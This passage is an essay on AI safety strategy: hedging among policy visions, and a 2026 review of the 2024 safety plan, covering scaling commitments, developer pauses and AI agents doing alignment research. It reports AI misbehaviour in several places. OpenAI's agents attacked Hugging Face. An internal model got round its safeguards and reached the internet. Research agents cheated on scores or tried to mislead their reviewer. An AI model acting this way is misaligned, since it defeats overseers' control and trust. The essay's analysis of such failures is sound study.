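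The visions differ in how and how much governments would be involved, whether a few projects or many would develop AI, and how countries would deal with each other. According to Delaney and colleagues, the choice between them depends on factual questions, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries. For example, someone who expects slow progress will think institutions have more time to adapt, and someone who expects AI to give one country a decisive military advantage will worry more about which country gets it.

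Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all the visions. A country that wants to stay ahead does not want rivals to steal its models, and countries that have agreed to slow down do not want a thief to restart the race. A wider American lead over China is useful in far fewer of them. It may help in a vision that relies on the United States to set the rules, but it looks less valuable in one that tries to preserve a balance of power, because a country that is falling behind may feel threatened.

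A policy group that can't decide between the visions can therefore start work on cybersecurity immediately. Before working to widen the American lead, it should try to settle the factual questions, because if it gets them wrong, its success could be harmful. Using the nine visions this way is better than counting how many support each objective, because a count doesn't show whether an objective is decisive in a vision or merely welcome.

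Delaney and colleagues describe their ratings of the visions as subjective. They rate feasibility and risk as red, yellow or green, so readers can see which ratings they disagree with, but the colours don't show whether a vision with one red rating is worse than one with three yellows. Two people could also agree on every colour and choose different visions because one most fears war and the other misaligned AI.

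### Portfolios

The foundation in the first table could split its money equally between the two bets instead of looking for a single robust project. If half the money did half the good, the two grants together would score 5.5, 5 and 4.5, with a largest regret of 3.5. Splitting the money is almost as good as the hedge, and the foundation could do it even if nobody had thought of the testing project.

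In his January 2017 talk *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what portfolio of work the field should want. He suggested that people try to change a feature of the world only if they can affect it significantly, it matters a lot to the outcome, and they know which direction is better. He thought the amount of well-directed safety work met these conditions and the date of AGI did not. PauseAI would disagree about the date, because it is confident that later is better.

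Features of the future that nobody tries to change can still affect what people should work on. For example, someone might choose different research if AGI were 5 years away instead of 50. Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios by multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of how much good a person's work would do in each, which he called leverage. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, and work aimed at an early arrival would do six times as much good in its scenario as other work would do in the late one. The result is ¼ × 6, or 1.5. Because this is above 1, the next person should prepare for an early arrival even though it is less likely.

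As more people do this, they take up the best projects and the leverage falls. Once it has fallen from six to four, the two kinds of work are equally valuable, and the next person can choose either. The field ends up with a mix of both, even though everyone in it is maximising expected value. This is a stronger argument for variety than a general dislike of risk, because people can also use it to decide when to stop diversifying.

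By 2026, anyone who expected AGI within a few years could argue for a portfolio by pointing to particular governments and companies. A treaty to pause AI might be the best option in some futures, but it is not realistic if the United States and China are at war. A government takeover of AI companies might be possible if the president's party controls Congress, but not if Congress is hostile. Transparency rules would be useful in many futures, while methods for checking treaty compliance would be vital in some and irrelevant in others. No single organisation has the skills to pursue all of these.

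Leicht, who had earlier argued against building a mass movement, thinks the actual portfolio in American politics is far too narrow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and many of them to spend money on AI policy. They will find only a handful of advocacy organisations able to use it. Most of these are betting that public concern about AI will keep growing, so they reject compromises now in the hope of a better law later.

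Leicht's main example is a draft bill by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft, admits to being biased, and thinks it would probably have failed anyway. The greater harm, Leicht argues, is that politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will now keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

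The groups that opposed the bill can reasonably reply that a movement gets better terms if politicians know it will reject a weak offer, and that rival safety groups would remove that pressure by accepting one. Investments in a financial portfolio do not usually undermine each other like this. If one safety group advertises for a bill while another advertises against it, Congress may conclude that the experts disagree. Leicht's advice is therefore most convincing for groups that would reach different politicians or work on different problems, and least convincing for groups that would fight over the same bill.

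Leicht accepts that no single organisation can cover the whole portfolio, and does not blame existing groups for specialising. An advocacy group that tried to back every strategy would have no clear message and few loyal supporters. The field can still be diverse if each organisation backs one strategy and funders make sure the strategies differ. Funders can do this better because they can compare groups and see what nobody is working on, but a field with only a few large funders may reflect those funders' preferences.

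Variety also protects against shared mistakes. Suppose five think tanks each have a 30 per cent chance of being ready for some political shock, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is ready is 83 per cent. Now suppose all five adopt the same planning model, which raises each one's chance to 50 per cent but makes them succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one is ready falls to 50 per cent, even though each think tank is better prepared than before. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a shared model and acknowledges this risk, but expects the benefits to be greater.

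### When hedging does too little

A hedge can also take money and people away from the actions that matter most. If the testing project in the first table scored one point less in every scenario (5, 4 and 4), dividing the money between the two bets would be better in all three. Yet minimax regret would still choose the hedge if the organisation compared only the three original projects. An organisation that wants to avoid regret can therefore choose a project that no set of probabilities would justify.

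Dividing the money between projects can reduce its total benefit, because half a grant may achieve much less than half the good of a full one. A research group that needs $10 million of computing power to test its method on a large model may learn almost nothing with $5 million. Other projects get most of their benefit from the first few staff, so splitting a budget among them does more good than giving it all to one.

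The objection is strongest if partial success does not count. Suppose only a score of 8 or more prevents a catastrophe. Then the hedge fails in all three scenarios, and so does dividing one budget between the bets. But the research bet succeeds if developers are willing, and the policy bet succeeds if they are resistant. Cybersecurity and transparency rules could turn out to be hedges of this kind, helping in nearly every scenario but never enough to prevent a catastrophe.

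In that case, the field would do better if two foundations each fully funded a different bet than if both funded the hedge. One bet or the other would prevent the catastrophe in two of the three scenarios. Each foundation would have to accept beforehand that its project might achieve nothing, and at least one of the two projects would certainly fail.

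## What happened to the assumptions behind the 2024 plan

By 2024 much of the AI safety field was relying on one plan, and enough has happened since to check its assumptions. The series *Have we already lost?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, reconstructs the plan as the writer understood it in mid-2024. The writer had helped draft the original proposal for a central part of the plan, so the series partly assesses the writer's own work.

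The plan had three steps. Developers would first gain time, mainly by promising to stop if their models became dangerous. A less popular option was for a careful company to get enough months ahead of its competitors that it could slow down. Researchers would then get AI systems to do safety research, using techniques that only had to work on models capable of making researchers two or three times as productive. Finally, people would turn that research into technical and policy solutions before anyone built superintelligence. The author thinks this last step got the least attention because many people hoped to improvise it.

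The series states four assumptions behind the plan:

- Nobody can halt AI development in the near future, but there may be enough political will for conditional commitments that allow a pause once the danger is clear.
- People have neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
- Researchers can get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak AI systems, with techniques that need not work on stronger ones.
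- People can specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI systems, even if those systems are good only at tasks that are easy to specify or check.

According to the author, the plan's supporters largely carried it out. They invested heavily in Anthropic, evaluations, safety techniques for current models, and scoping out harder research, such as interpretability, that AI systems might later take over. In Weiss's terms, where the plan failed, the fault was therefore mostly in its theory rather than its implementation.

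One commenter objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and not the whole field's plan. They said that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had worked to keep other plans possible. The objection is fair, since PauseAI, for example, never accepted that a halt was out of reach. But many of the field's technical researchers supported the plan, so its assumptions are still worth checking.

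### Whether developers would stop

A responsible scaling policy makes a company's further development of AI models depend on test results. The company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections each would require, and tests its models as they improve. If a test finds a dangerous ability before the protections are ready, the company pauses development until they are. People who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy, because anyone who thought the fears were exaggerated would expect the tests never to lead to a pause.

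In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that such promises were often vague and thinly justified. He compared them to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves. Mature research, he argued, could take decades. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the questions they had left open.

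Companies revised their policies but made weaker promises. *Have we already lost?* reports that the policies other developers wrote after Anthropic's were much less strict, that many don't cover withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly broken its own by early 2026. Anthropic's version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if protections were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But Anthropic also disclosed more, including a risk report that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #157*, put at over 100 pages.

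A company can easily promise to stop even if its competitors don't, but the promise is hard to keep when the time comes, because by then the model is valuable and competitors are close. Karnofsky's proposed test would not have caught this problem, because weakening a promise also counts as revising it.

Yet developers did slow down in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this hurt its competitive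 position. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* notes that OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of alignment failures.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

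A conditional commitment was supposed to stop development before something went wrong, on terms that outsiders could read beforehand. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is close to what the plan's supporters had wanted, because its developer found a problem and did not release the model. But OpenAI's two training pauses came after incidents, and Anthropic's managers decided for themselves how long their delay would last.

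These pauses also gained the world less time than they lasted. If the leading company delays a model by six weeks and a rival was due to finish a similar one four weeks after the leader's original date, the world gets only four extra weeks. If the rival was already ahead, the delay adds no time.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a pause has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had also reported a delay to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides when its protections are good enough, and it released new models ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and again in November.

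### Political will, late and without a law

The pauses came with much more public support for slowing down than most people had expected in 2024. In January 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI #152*, reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had talked about coordinating a conditional pause. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed almost immediately. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the notes to Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

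Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), in its longer edition, says OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. Mowshowitz says it allowed the labs to meet and agree on safety standards, and asked them to admit outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no penalty.

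In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law. According to UA.News, it could forbid companies to train or release models above a given level of ability without matching protections, with a public authority setting the levels. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal the same day, under which a company must have safeguards in place before its systems pass each level of intelligence. They didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

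Amodei's proposal is essentially a responsible scaling policy for everyone. Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause partly because competitors might not stop, and a law would remove that excuse. Critics had reason to be wary of Anthropic helping to write such a law. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, called it similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. One of Anthropic's main lobbyists then promised changes to how the bill treated state laws, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed.

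The plan's supporters were right that nobody would halt AI development in the next two years, but wrong to rely on voluntary promises, which weakened before the most serious incidents of 2026. Congress had not passed a law setting binding conditions by early December, so it is still unclear whether there is enough political will for one.

### Whether people needed AI's help

The assumption that people could not solve alignment by themselves in time has held so far. *Have we already lost?* lists several ambitious research programmes that had not had major success by April 2026, including mechanistic interpretability, the Alignment Research Center's work on drawing out what a model knows, and attempts to build AI scientists that are not agents.

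These programmes may have needed more time or people, so their record doesn't prove that human researchers can't solve the problem. In October 2026 some researchers claimed that most neurons in a neural network each have a single meaning that people can label. Mowshowitz thought the first reactions were exaggerated, but he also thought the finding made the task look considerably easier. Paul Christiano, who now leads the Alignment Research Center, is still working on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail.

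This assumption also depends on the previous one. If governments could agree on a twenty-year pause, people might have time to do the research themselves. A supporter who became more hopeful about a law in late 2026 should therefore have become a little less sure that safety has to depend on AIs doing the research.

### Two tests of AI systems as researchers

AI systems do useful work for their developers. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that they produce most of the code at major AI companies. The plan also needed them to do safety research, and two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well they do research.

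In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known kinds of misbehaviour to correct, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes and got a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

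The score was designed to be hard to game. It measures the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes on each benchmark, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent closes half the gap. The score is the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, which means that a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark stayed hidden throughout. Methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities did not count.

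On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. Methods the team picked for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

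Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with people gave the agents an advantage. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose every idea, from a person or an agent, has a 2 per cent chance of being excellent. The chance of getting at least one excellent idea is then about 8 per cent with four human ideas and 95 per cent with 150 agent ideas. The agents could therefore win even if their ideas were no better on average. This hardly matters for the plan, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher cost the team $150.

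In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 of credit for running AI models and access to the web. The original authors marked the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

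| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a model to stop a known kind of misbehaviour | Answer an open research question |
| AI model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol in a repeat of one case |
| Who judged the work | An automatic evaluator, with a hidden benchmark | Researchers who had spent months on the same question |
| Result | Better than the best human idea on seven problems out of seven | Two rejections out of two |

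The two agents in the second study did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small, improvised datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

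Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both studies used models that developers have since improved on. But because both relied mainly on the same model, the difference in results probably reflects the tasks more than the model's general ability. Opus 4.8 did well when it could try many methods and get a reliable score for each, and badly when it had to decide what counted as an answer.

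### Which problems people can specify

The assumption that researchers can get useful safety work from current systems has therefore held for work that a computer can score. Progress in other fields fits the same pattern. In October 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had designed more efficient quantum circuits. According to Business Standard, the model tried again after an automatic evaluator scored each design.

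It is still unclear whether people can specify the safety problems that matter most. Chen and colleagues chose deception and flattery because benchmarks for them already existed. They warn that some dangerous failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. The policy half of the plan's last step is even harder to measure, because there are no benchmarks for policy work such as treaties.

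The second half of 2026 also gave people more reason to distrust the work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported results. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

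In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is the closest anyone has come to the plan's central idea of using current AI to make future AI safer. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of score the team used to judge it, so the result may not carry over to other behaviour. The study's team also has ties to Anthropic, which would benefit if the approach worked.

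The plan also assumed, though the list of four omits it, that AI would speed up safety research enough to keep pace with capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. In November 2026 METR published a partly redacted report on how much AI was speeding up AI development. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) summarised it as showing that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor twice as fast as a year earlier. The same week, Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #194* a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

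Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses this imbalance by exempting safety work from the wait. Its effect will depend on how honestly the company separates safety work from other research. A better way to train agents, for example, could count as either.

### The author's reasons for pessimism and optimism

Besides the weaker commitments and the disappointing research, *Have we already lost?* attributes its pessimism to faster AI progress, the field's dependence on Anthropic, and an American government that opposed "AI safety" and had antagonised its allies. It says coding could be almost completely automated by 2028. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the best model on METR's graph of task length reached 41 minutes at the end of 2024 and 2 hours 53 minutes a year later. In February 2026 METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to about 12.

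*Have we already lost?* still concluded that the answer was no. Some of the reasons given in its last part are old: hardly anyone wants to die, the American public distrusts AI, and most government institutes and company safety teams still exist. Others were new in 2026. Concrete dangers, such as Mythos's ability to find security flaws, had made the risk easier to take seriously. European governments also seemed more willing to defy the United States after sending troops to Greenland, although a commenter pointed out that they had sent only about 200.

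The author was also encouraged that Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI, which made it more plausible that a careful company could get a lead and use it for safety. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, so it has used a lead this way at least once. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race, and that it could set the example from second place.

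Some of the optimism did not last. In April the author wrote that models were still bad at covert action, that their written reasoning was fairly honest, and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a lab's processes. Three months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By October, 80,000 Hours was warning that OpenAI's models were becoming impossible to monitor. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November, Christiano argued that the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents were not trying to take over and did not treat people as obstacles. He thought that current remedies were "promising but partial" and that developers should probably slow down immediately.

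A commenter on the series had written that if Claude began to scheme early, Anthropic could publish the evidence, which would be a better argument for slowing down than anything the company had done before. The model that caused the alarm was OpenAI's instead, but the pauses and calls for pacing did come after the attack. The attack can therefore count as evidence against the plan's technical assumptions and for its political one.

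### How organisations changed course

In early 2025, long before the series appeared, warnings circulated among AI governance researchers that many of their strategies were obsolete. Many researchers had planned for another Democratic administration, or for rules that Washington might copy from Europe. The Chinese company DeepSeek had matched a recent American advance at much lower cost, which made it riskier to rely on a long American lead. Developers also seemed likely to use their best models internally for longer, so laws that applied only at release would not cover that use. The warnings came with recommendations to communicate with the public, work with Republicans, and take jobs inside the leading labs.

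The advice about laws has held up, since the incidents of 2026 involved models still in testing or internal use. The advice about jobs is more doubtful. One safety researcher objected at the time that freely available models had moved closer to the frontier over the previous year, and that people outside the labs were mostly better placed to do research than people inside.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate on helping people work on the risks of AGI. The organisation thought there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and said it would need a faster-moving culture. Many of its staff already considered AI the most important problem, so the change was mostly a decision to act on an existing belief.

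By October 2026 its advice was more urgent. In a post for staff at AI companies, Rob Wiblin asked whether their projects had been "overtaken by events". He told them to consider whether their current work was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, or to keep it from going badly. If it wasn't, he said, they should move immediately. This is good advice for someone whose project will finish too late to matter, but it is riskier for a whole field, because people who change projects after every shock will never finish slower work, some of which will be useful if progress is slower than they fear. Mowshowitz similarly told readers in November to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

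Other groups moved towards slowing AI down, as the AI Futures Project did with Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. UA.News reports that Anthropic itself moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 other employees.

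### Signposts that planners could have set in 2024

The plan's supporters could have noticed some of these problems earlier if they had chosen signposts and decided how to respond to each. The signposts below use only events that people could have imagined in 2024.

| Assumption | Signpost | When it appeared | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep conditional commitments | A leading developer adopts a policy that never requires it to stop, or removes such a requirement | In rivals' early policies, then clearly in February 2026 | Work on laws instead of promises |
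| Governments will support those commitments | A new president cancels the 2023 executive order on AI | January 2025 | Turn to the states and to Republicans |
| People need AI's help | Researchers working without AI find a method that makes a leading model reliably safe | Not by December 2026 | Rely less on AI researchers |
| AI can do useful safety research | AI-designed methods beat human ideas and also pass a hidden test | August 2026 | Give agents more of the work that computers can score |
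| People can specify the problems | Experts accept an AI system's answer to an open research question | Not in the July 2026 study | Pay people to turn vague problems into tests |

The presidential election was the easiest signpost to set, since everyone knew its date and either candidate could win. A policy group could have prepared a set of proposals for each outcome in the summer of 2024. The speed of AI progress would have been harder to track, because METR's measure of task length did not exist yet. A group could still have asked developers every few months what share of their code AI wrote.

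Good signposts are easy to choose in hindsight, and people in 2024 might have picked others that never appeared or gave false alarms. The signposts about commitments would still have given early warning, because rivals' weaker policies were public long before Anthropic revised its own. They also mattered most, since laws take years to pass. Transformer notes that California had just rejected AI regulation at the end of 2024, but had passed a law by December 2025, when New York was about to do the same. People who had started working on state laws by then already had some results when Anthropic dropped its pledge two months later.
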